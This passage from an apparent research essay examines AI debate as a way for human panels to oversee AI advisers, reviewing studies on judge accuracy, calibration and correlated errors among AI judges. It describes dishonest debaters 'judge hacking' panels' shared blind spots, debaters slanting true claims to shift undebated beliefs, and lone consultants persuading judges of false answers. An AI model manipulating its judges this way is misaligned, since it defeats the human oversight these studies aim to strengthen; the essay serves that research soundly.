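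When the judge had learned only from randomly chosen squares, consultancy made it less accurate at naming a picture's category as the consultant became more skillful, by 3 to 23 percentage points. Accuracy under debate hardly changed, so debate was well ahead at full skill. But a much simpler method, which showed the judge random squares and averaged its opinions over every possible choice of four, did almost as well. Debate beat it by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The opponent apparently helped by keeping the other agent away from the rare squares that fooled the judge.

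After the researchers trained judges to expect that someone had selected the evidence, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. With handwritten digits, judges who knew which answer the agent was defending were right 94% of the time in consultancy and 88% to 94% of the time in debate, depending on the rules.

These pictures may be an unusually easy case for random evidence, because four random squares often give a fair idea of a picture, while four random lines from a novel seldom give a fair idea of its plot. The debaters also could not use words, so they could not explain anything to the judge. Still, the result suggests that debate could beat consultancy even when the judge hasn't followed the arguments. The opponent may only have prevented a one-sided choice of evidence, and the city might do that more cheaply by having a librarian pick the fish studies.

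### When a win is evidence of truth

Winning a debate is evidence that a side is right if the right side wins more often than the wrong one would. The theory and the experiments suggest that this requires several things:

- The debaters are about equally able, and both are trying to win.
- The side with the truth can find the flaw in the other's argument, or the rules protect it when it can't.
- The dispute ends in a question that the judge can answer better than by guessing.
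- The judge really does check the answer, and does not just note who sounded surer.

A simple calculation shows how these combine. Let *s* be the probability that the debate narrows to a step that really decides the question, and *j* the probability that the judge gets that step right. Suppose the judge can only guess when the debate does not narrow in this way. The judge's accuracy is then

*a* = *sj* + (1 − *s*)/2

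and the likelihood ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*), as before. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of dispute | *s* | *j* | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a published experiment found | 0.9 | 0.95 | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| A long argument whose flaws are hard to locate | 0.5 | 0.95 | 72.5% | 2.6 |
| A moral principle that people judge slightly better than chance | 0.9 | 0.55 | 54.5% | 1.2 |

The calculation favors debate, because a skilled liar could make the judge do worse than guessing when nobody can locate the flaw. But it shows that good debaters cannot make up for a judge who gets the last step wrong half the time. In the third row, even a debate that always narrowed perfectly would give a ratio of 1.2.

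A win is also evidence only about the question debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them for its own reasons. They show mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly enough not to risk losing, and that the information these statements give about an unrelated matter can build up with each round. The fish advocate might win fairly, using only true claims, but pick examples that all show one fish farming company in a bad light. The citizens would then reach the right verdict on fish, but also form an opinion of the company, which nobody had debated.

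For the moral principle, the result depends entirely on *j*, which nobody knows. People may judge a narrow question, such as the one about a minute of equal pain, more reliably than a whole policy for the city's kitchens. If so, a debate that narrows the dispute would improve their verdict even though no one can check the last step. But narrow questions can also mislead, because a skilled debater can choose an example in which the wrong answer feels right. The experiments with stories, programs and mathematics don't show which effect is larger, because the researchers had the answers in all of them.

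## Choosing and combining the judges

How reliably the citizens would judge that final step depends partly on what they believed before the debate. One of the twelve may fish every weekend, and another may have campaigned against fish farms for years. When either names a winner, the verdict reflects both the debate and their earlier convictions. Belief bias makes these two influences harder to separate, because an argument looks better to someone who already accepts its conclusion.

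### Recording beliefs before the debate

The city can separate the two by asking each citizen, before and after the debate, how likely the advocate is to be right. Dividing the final odds by the starting odds gives the likelihood ratio that the citizen in effect assigned to the debate. Someone who moved from 40% to 70% assigned it a ratio of 3.5, while someone who moved from 85% to 90% ended up more confident but assigned it a ratio of only 1.6.

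This calculation measures how much weight the citizens gave the debate, which may be more or less than it deserved. To find out what it deserved, researchers need questions with known answers. They can then compare judges who started out wrong with judges who started out right, and count how many in each group changed their minds:

likelihood ratio of a switch = P(switch if wrong at first) / P(switch if right at first)

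Starting beliefs can't inflate this ratio the way they inflate overall accuracy, because a judge who was right all along never counts as a success. They can still affect the ratio if judges who start out wrong are also less confident, which is a reason to record confidence too.

### One adviser against a judge who was right

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded candidates' starting beliefs about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm opinions but published studies could settle the facts. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views about the disease, and half were skeptical of those views. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They then judged each claim again after either a debate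 or a consultancy conducted with GPT-4o.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59% to 64% among the skeptics.

Accuracy fell most when the lone consultant argued against the initial answer of a judge with mainstream views, dropping from 65.5% to 52.6% across 116 sessions. The judges had started out right in 76 of these sessions, so the consultant was usually arguing for the wrong answer, and it won them over in 46 of the 76. In the other 40 sessions the judges had started out wrong, and the consultant corrected them in 31. They therefore accepted a true argument 78% of the time and a false one 61% of the time, a ratio of about 1.3. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement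 frequently made judges resist, but the judges in this group seem to have yielded too readily, since they would have been right more often if they had ignored the consultant.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing only one side, they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

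### Deferring to a system that is usually right

The consultants in that experiment were correct about half the time, but a city would be unlikely to buy a system that unreliable. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the more realistic case in which people know that the system is usually but not always correct.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answers, then questioned an OpenAI model that had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answers. Half of them had first read arguments by an AI system for both possible answers. This half moved less toward the model's answer and did better on the question it had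 got wrong, but their overall gain was not significantly larger than the other half's.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to investigate, to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. A citizen who looks up the lidocaine studies after hearing the system's recommendation could likewise become more confident in a wrong recommendation. If the citizens don't yet know which side the system recommended, the city should not tell them until they have voted.

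Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning of the model had helped. In the general-knowledge data, however, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

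To see how well that strategy can work, suppose people know the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of the other 80. Together they get 76 right without anyone evaluating an argument. The gain disappears if the model also gets those 20 right. A panel could likewise do well on fish because a hospital dietitian already has knowledge the system lacks. That knowledge would be useful to the city, but the panel's success would not show that citizens can recognize a sound argument without it.

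These experiments used old models, and Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tried. Neither experiment included a full debate with replies.

### People who changed their minds after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the wrong one. They all then chose between two more specific statements on the same subject and rated their confidence. Most participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, while the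 others questioned a single copy.

The table shows how often people chose the right specific statement. The last column applies the usual rough conversion to their final accuracy.

| Procedure | Sample | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 0.95 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 1.7 |
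| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 1.9 |

The gains after debate were statistically significant with and without voting, but the change after consultancy was not. However, the ratios describe final verdicts, which still partly reflect what people believed at the start. After the debate, people who started with the mistaken general view were right 44% of the time, up from 20%, while those who started with the correct one were right 70% of the time, up from 62%. The samples are also small, so the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points, and the ratio of 1.4 could be anything from 0.9 to 2.1. For the weighted vote, the range is roughly 1.2 to 3.2.

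Counting changes of mind shows more clearly what the arguments contributed. The next table gives these counts for both sets of experiments, calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Procedure | Switched, if wrong at first | Switched, if right at first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | Consultancy | 42% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | Debate | 43% | 13% | 3.2 |
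| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |

Debate and consultancy corrected mistaken judges about equally often. They differed in how many correct judges they misled, an error that an opponent should help prevent. The two debate ratios are close despite the different subjects, but the ratio of 3.3 is based on only four people who abandoned a right answer, and its plausible range is about 1.2 to 9.

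Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. At least one of the supposedly true statements, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable. The study also had no control group that answered twice with nothing in between.

### Voting and discussion

The groups of three in the voting results never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterward from people who had judged the same debate. After the debate, weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. Both methods were right in 14 more groups than before the debate, so the weighted vote's two-group lead did not change.

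There is better evidence that participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. After a debate, they were right in 61% of all their judgments, but in 75% of those they made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. The implied ratio of right to wrong judgments rises from 1.6 to 3. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a city that relied on them alone would discard most of its panel's opinions.

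Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy after consultancy, rising from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Discussion had a similar effect in another experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in online groups of up to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion did help the Argentine students whom Massolo and Traversi asked to judge arguments about abortion. They were judging whether conclusions followed, and a student who spots a gap in an argument can show it to the others. People who have read the same debate about an unfamiliar subject may have little new to tell one another.

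### AI judges, and panels where the wrong side won

The city might consider replacing some citizens with AI judges, which are cheaper and don't tire. Carro and colleagues tested eight models and found that debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favored whichever side came first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side opened and 27% when the false side did.

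The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so a debate could give them little new information. To imitate people who start out mistaken, the researchers instructed some judges to adopt the false general view. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers further toward the view it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that view was correct and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Results differed for other models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate in both conditions.

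Carro and colleagues then had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

| AI panel | Minority judges assigned the true view | Minority judges assigned the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
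| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Wrong positions beat right ones more often than the reverse only in panels of identical judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and even there the difference was not statistically significant in the main test. In panels that mixed different models, right positions won more often. The difference between mixed and identical panels was significant with seven judges but not with three. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political party, so the mix of models may not be the reason. The human groups showed no such pattern. During discussion, seven people switched to the wrong answer and six to the right one.

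Carro and colleagues suggest that the result from identical panels could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that seems weak, because the judges had been told to hold a view and may have held it more stubbornly when it was false. Conformity had a much clearer effect. In three-judge panels of one model, 25% of minority judges switched, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panels were required to agree, 54% of minority judges switched and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The city should therefore not require its citizens to be unanimous, although nobody has tested a unanimity rule on human panels in this setting.

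### Errors that more judges cannot fix

Adding judges helps when one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, as when one mishears a word and another loses concentration. Suppose each of the twelve citizens has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, their errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. The majority is then right 75% of the time, which raises the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 3. With 101 citizens, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

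An error is systematic when the same cause pushes many judges in the same direction. For example, people may all underrate pain in animals without facial expressions. If this reduces each citizen's chance of being right about fish to 40%, a panel of twelve that decides by majority vote is right only 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 is right 2% of the time. The larger panel would also look more convincing, because its citizens would agree consistently.

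Real panels usually lie somewhere between full independence and full agreement. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, includes a formula for how much the share of mistaken votes varies from question to question. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the variance of that share is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

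By one measure, a panel of *K* judges with correlation *ρ* between them is equivalent to *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve citizens are equivalent to 2.8 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 3.4. In one study, the best models shared most of their mistakes, and the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

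A capable debater can make a judge's systematic errors more damaging by looking for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, whose 2026 paper Carro and colleagues summarize, call this judge hacking. They argue that a dishonest debater could win this way, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. A panel's record on ordinary questions would then overstate its reliability, because a debater trying to win will steer toward the questions on which the panel is weakest. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued fixed statements, so their figures apply to typical claims rather than those a debater would choose to mislead the judges.

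The judges on the fish panel need to differ in the mistakes they are likely to make. Twelve people of different ages and religions who all eat salmon every week may all make the same error, the one that matters most. An angler, a vegetarian, a fish farmer and someone who dislikes seafood would be a better panel, even if they came from one neighborhood.

### A procedure for the twelve citizens

The city could combine these precautions as follows:

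1. Have each citizen judge 20 practice debates on questions of fish biology with known answers, using the same two AI systems. Assign each system the true side half the time. The citizens state a confidence between 50% and 100% with each verdict.
2. Before the real debate, have every citizen privately write down their general view about fish, which side they favor on each disputed claim, and how sure they are.
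3. Give everyone both sides in full, with the clerk checking quotations. Half of the citizens read the advocate first and the other half read the opponent first.
4. Collect a second private verdict and confidence rating before anyone discusses the debate.
5. Weight the votes by confidence, using the practice results to decide what each level of confidence is worth. Publish the totals from before and after the debate.

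The practice round is necessary because people use numbers differently. Twenty questions are too few to rate one citizen, since the margin of error would be about 20 points, but the twelve citizens together would produce 240 judgments. The clerk could use these to find out how often citizens who said "90%" were right. If they were right 75% of the time, every "90%" vote should count as 75%.

The weights follow from likelihood ratios. If citizens' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A vote at a level of confidence that proved right with frequency *a* should therefore have the weight

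*w* = log[*a*/(1 − *a*)]

With natural logarithms, a vote that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 75% vote therefore outweighs two 60% votes but not three. Votes cast at a confidence level where people do no better than chance get no weight. The city shouldn't convert the winning margin into a probability, because the margin would exaggerate the evidence if the citizens shared the same errors.

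No one has tested this whole procedure. Carro and colleagues weighted votes by people's stated confidence without calibrating it first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* still lists confidence weighting, pooled judgments and discussion among its open research questions.

### Where it could fail on a moral question

The practice round resembles the real task fairly closely for the biological claims, but not for the principle that equal suffering matters equally. A citizen might be good at noticing when a debater misreports an experiment without having any special insight into how much a trout's pain matters. The city could add practice questions about ethics, but the ones with agreed answers are too easy to be a useful test. AISI assumes in its agenda that whatever people judge has a quality someone could in theory know. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized subjects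 because many have no objective answer to measure accuracy against.

A person's confidence about an experiment on lidocaine partly reflects how much they understood, but their confidence about a moral principle may reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose ten citizens favor the principle with 60% confidence and two reject it with 99% confidence. If the clerk used those numbers uncorrected, the two would win, with a combined weight of 9.2 against 4.1 for the ten. On factual questions, the clerk can correct for this because past answers show that people who say "99%" are right much less often than that, but there is no such record for the moral principle.

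Systematic errors are also harder to find. AISI lists moral blind spots, limited attention and mistakes in reasoning among the flaws that human judges can bring to supervising AI. Looking for disagreement won't reveal a blind spot that all of a panel's members share. Twelve Englishmen in 1800 might have agreed, confidently and before any discussion, that women should not vote. Including women would have helped, but the panel on farmed fish can't include the animals concerned.

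Some disagreement may not be error. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' *AI alignment is a human problem* lists "plural and contested values" as an obstacle to human supervision of AI, separate from biased judgment. If two citizens weigh an animal's relation to people differently, and neither has misunderstood anything, averaging their votes does not cancel out a mistake. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) likewise distinguishes actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective sense, and notes that it is debatable whether the second category exists. A panel of twelve people who resemble the city's residents can give a rough estimate of what those residents would accept after hearing both sides, but even a unanimous panel could be wrong about what fish are owed.

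The city could therefore count votes on the two kinds of premise differently. Weighting votes by calibrated confidence makes sense for the claim that fish suffer, because some citizens may judge the evidence better than others and the practice round can show which ones do. Nobody has shown that any citizen is a better judge of the principle, so each should have one vote on it. It is still worth recording citizens' views on the principle before the debate. If seven citizens accept it beforehand and eight afterward, residents can see that most of the majority came from convictions citizens already held, and little of it from either AI system's arguments.

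## Adding evidence from outside the argument

A debate may give the citizens little evidence about whether equal suffering matters equally, because they may judge its last step hardly better than by guessing. They could also use Goldman's other four sources of evidence: agreement from further experts, other experts' appraisals of the rivals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. If this outside evidence is independent of the debate, the citizens can multiply its likelihood ratio by the debate's. For a citizen who starts at even odds, a ratio of 1.2 from the debate and 5 from the outside evidence would give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

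### Agreement between AI systems

The city could ask two more AI systems whether the advocate is right. Suppose each of the three systems endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If their errors are independent, three endorsements have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which should raise an undecided citizen's confidence from 50% to 89%. If the second and third systems are copies of the first, the combined ratio is still 2, and the citizen's confidence should rise only to 67%.

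Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. When two sources, *X* and *Y*, both believe a claim, the combined ratio is

[P(*X* believes it | true) / P(*X* believes it | false)] × [P(*Y* believes it | *X* does, true) / P(*Y* believes it | *X* does, false)]

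A blind follower always agrees, so the second fraction is 1. It is also 1 if the follower agrees 80% of the time regardless of whether the guru is right. If the follower agrees 90% of the time when the guru is right and 60% when he is wrong, the fraction is 1.5. If the guru's own ratio is 2, the combined ratio is then 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be worth something. The second expert may have separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or may listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and still agree. Language models seldom have separate evidence about fish, because developers train them on much of the same text. One model can look for objections to another's argument, but if they share blind spots, it will tend to miss the objections the other missed.

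Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity score is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they gave the same wrong answer. Across 130 models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*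 (2025) reports the same trend, and also reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer.

Newer measurements suggest that a panel of models provides much less independent evidence than its size implies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for panels of correlated judges, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about one time in 10,000. Nine independent endorsements with a ratio of 2 would have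 a combined ratio of 512. If they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent endorsements, the combined ratio would be between 4 and 5, though this is a rough use of the formula.

Other subjects give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different developers. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

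An obvious remedy is to buy the second system from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models by measuring false agreement, which happens when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

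*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The formula predicts only a small gain. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower false agreement more, to 6.8% even at the higher correlation.

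All these studies needed an answer key, so they can't show how far models share errors on questions without one, such as what we owe fish. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with people on moral cases. Most models' verdicts closely matched the human majority's, but models and people gave different moral grounds. This difference could be encouraging, because sources that reach the same verdict for different reasons are more likely to be independent. But it also means that agreement on familiar cases may not extend to new ones. If a citizen condemns kicking a dog because it betrays the dog's trust, and a model condemns it because the dog suffers, they could easily disagree about how to treat trout.

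### Who could certify a moral reasoner

Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement. A university gives degrees to students who have mastered the methods and facts its examiners consider fundamental, so a degree is about as reliable as the examiners' judgment.

A philosophy department could examine the fish advocate in this way, testing whether it describes rival moral theories fairly and whether its conclusions follow from them. A pass would be evidence that the system is a weak moral expert, but it would not show that the system's moral premises are true, because the moral credentials problem applies to the examiners too.

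A developer might prefer an AI examiner, which costs less and works faster. But Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. If an AI examiner and the advocate shared a mistaken view about animals, the examiner would probably mark the mistake as correct.

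Levy argues that people already need expertise to use any of these sources well. A novice choosing an examiner faces the original problem again, and agreement among experts is no easier to use. Critics of climate science dismiss its consensus as groupthink, and to answer them a novice would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is appropriate, since biologists have to take much of evolutionary theory on trust, but the right amount differs between fields.

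Levy's charge seems too strong for agreement between AI systems. Researchers can give nine models a thousand questions and count their shared mistakes, which would be hard to do with nine professors. A citizen who learns that nine models are worth about two votes can discount their unanimity without knowing how any of them works. Levy could fairly reply that this citizen is only extending trust to a new case, by trusting Kohli. His charge holds in full for the appraisal of a moral reasoner. An examiner who thinks that only feelings count and one who thinks that duties depend on relationships could each fail the system the other prefers, and the city would have to know some ethics to choose between them.

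### What the developer wants

Information about interests is often easier for a novice to get than information about competence. Goldman's rule is that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should place more trust in the unbiased one. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (Companies may also have chosen to study the drugs they expected to do well, so the gap need not all be bias.)

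The rule compares two experts, so it doesn't help when the advocate and the opponent are copies of one model from one developer. The city can still ask how likely the developer's system would be to argue for fish even if fish mattered less than the system claims. If the developer's published guidelines instruct the model to speak up for neglected animals, it might do so 95% of the time whether or not the principle is correct, and its recommendation would have a ratio of 1. If the developer's largest customer were a salmon company, the same recommendation would be stronger evidence, because it would go against the developer's interests.

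Even when a developer has no stake in fish, its commercial incentives are a reason for suspicion, because customers come back to a system whose advice they like. The city could ask the developer who rated the model's answers to moral questions, what instructions the raters had, and whether the developer had ever changed the model after complaints about its views on animals. From the answers, the city could learn which way the training might have pushed the model, but not whether the resulting view is false. A model's account of its reasoning can't settle the matter either, because it can leave out or misdescribe what produced the answer.

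Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because every expert the novice consults will then confirm it. His example is a research community that has excluded some points of view and so fails to gather certain kinds of evidence. AI developers may be such a community. If they all train their systems on similar writing and hire similar raters, one developer's system can repeat the bias of another's even if the two developers share no financial interest.

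Levy points out that interests are hard to weigh when both sides have them, since climate scientists also depend on grants and care about prestige. Interests are easier to weigh when they are specific and one-sided. A citizen can see why an AI system paid for by a salmon company might play down the pain of salmon without understanding fish biology.

### Records on questions with answers

Goldman argues that novices can judge an expert's past record even if they couldn't have worked out the right answers themselves, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (novices can assess it too) later. In 2001, almost nobody could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can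 tell that a repair worked. Many such questions have thousands of possible answers, so someone who keeps getting them right is unlikely to be guessing.

By this standard, AI systems have an excellent record in some fields, where people can check their work without relying on how convincing it sounds. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so people who can't follow the proof can still learn whether it is correct. Researchers can also compare a model's calculations with answers they already know.

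A record of excellence at proofs may be weak evidence of good moral judgment. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often systems with good moral judgment excel at proofs than systems with bad moral judgment do. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second excel, the ratio is about 1.06. When nearly every leading system is excellent at mathematics, that skill does little to help the citizens identify which systems are right about fish.

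Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a task for which no one has an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. If we treat the preferences as correct, the implied ratios are 1.5 for the model and 3.3 for the other researchers.

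Only Fable 5 did clearly better than chance, and its margin was narrow. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. So models that excel at tasks with checkable answers can still be poor judges on tasks without them.

The test is limited evidence about transfer. With 92 pairs, each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The 77% is estimated from scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals in a pair. The models also had difficulty partly because they misunderstood the task. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs that responded to different questions, Fable 5 matched the researchers 69% of the time.

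The human scores matter as much as the models'. Baig and colleagues report that, before discussion and without selecting for confidence, a researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion and selecting for confident judgments raised this to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it further. If experts in an empirical field agree so little about which work is worth doing, a system's agreement with a few ethicists about fish would be a weak track record.

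Levy's example of a car mechanic shows another way a track record can mislead. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, if the city's system has cut the hospital's food bill every year for five years, it can find cheap food, but the savings are not evidence on the moral question of whether the hospital should pay more to spare fish.

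The city could build a record that is more relevant to the biology. Before a laboratory publishes a new study of pain in shrimp or carp, the clerk could ask the advocate to predict the result and write the prediction down. After 50 predictions, the citizens would know something about how well the system understands the biology, regardless of how persuasive it is. They would need to make a deliberate effort to use the record, since people who had seen a chatbot give terrible advice kept following its advice.

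No published result will show whether a moral principle is correct. The closest substitute might be a later moral consensus. If a system trained only on writing from before 1700 argued against slavery, its record would be impressive, assuming that people today are right about slavery and that nobody steered the system toward their answer. Even then, it would be one success, on a question that some people at the time already got right.

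### Asking the same question in different words

A record of how consistent a system's verdicts are requires no agreed moral answers. If two descriptions of a case differ only in ways that don't matter morally, they deserve the same verdict. A system that gives them different verdicts must be wrong about at least one, and the citizens can see this without knowing which. The system's error rate, averaged over both descriptions, is therefore at least half the rate at which its verdicts change between them.

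In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran such a check on 2,939 personal conflicts posted to a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is to blame. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. On a smaller sample, the researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict.

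| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (differences among three runs on the same text) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as friends taking the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a more neutral point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |

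Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story changed them much more, and so did procedural choices that no one would consider morally relevant. If the retold stories deserved the same verdicts as the originals, at least 12% of the verdicts on the two versions were wrong. But some changes may have been reasonable, because a retelling can alter what a reader infers about the people involved, and an added cue can be real information.

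In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models first said neither was at fault. After the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three blamed him. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, changing 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. A dispute about fish among thoughtful citizens is probably closer to the unstable cases.

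Models built to reason at length before answering also changed about 19% of their verdicts in the smaller sample. All these models are now old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show much improvement, and the older models also mostly kept their verdicts after minor edits. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) also used few scenarios, but found inconsistency of up to 78% in its most extreme settings, even when the model had a fixed school of moral thought to follow.

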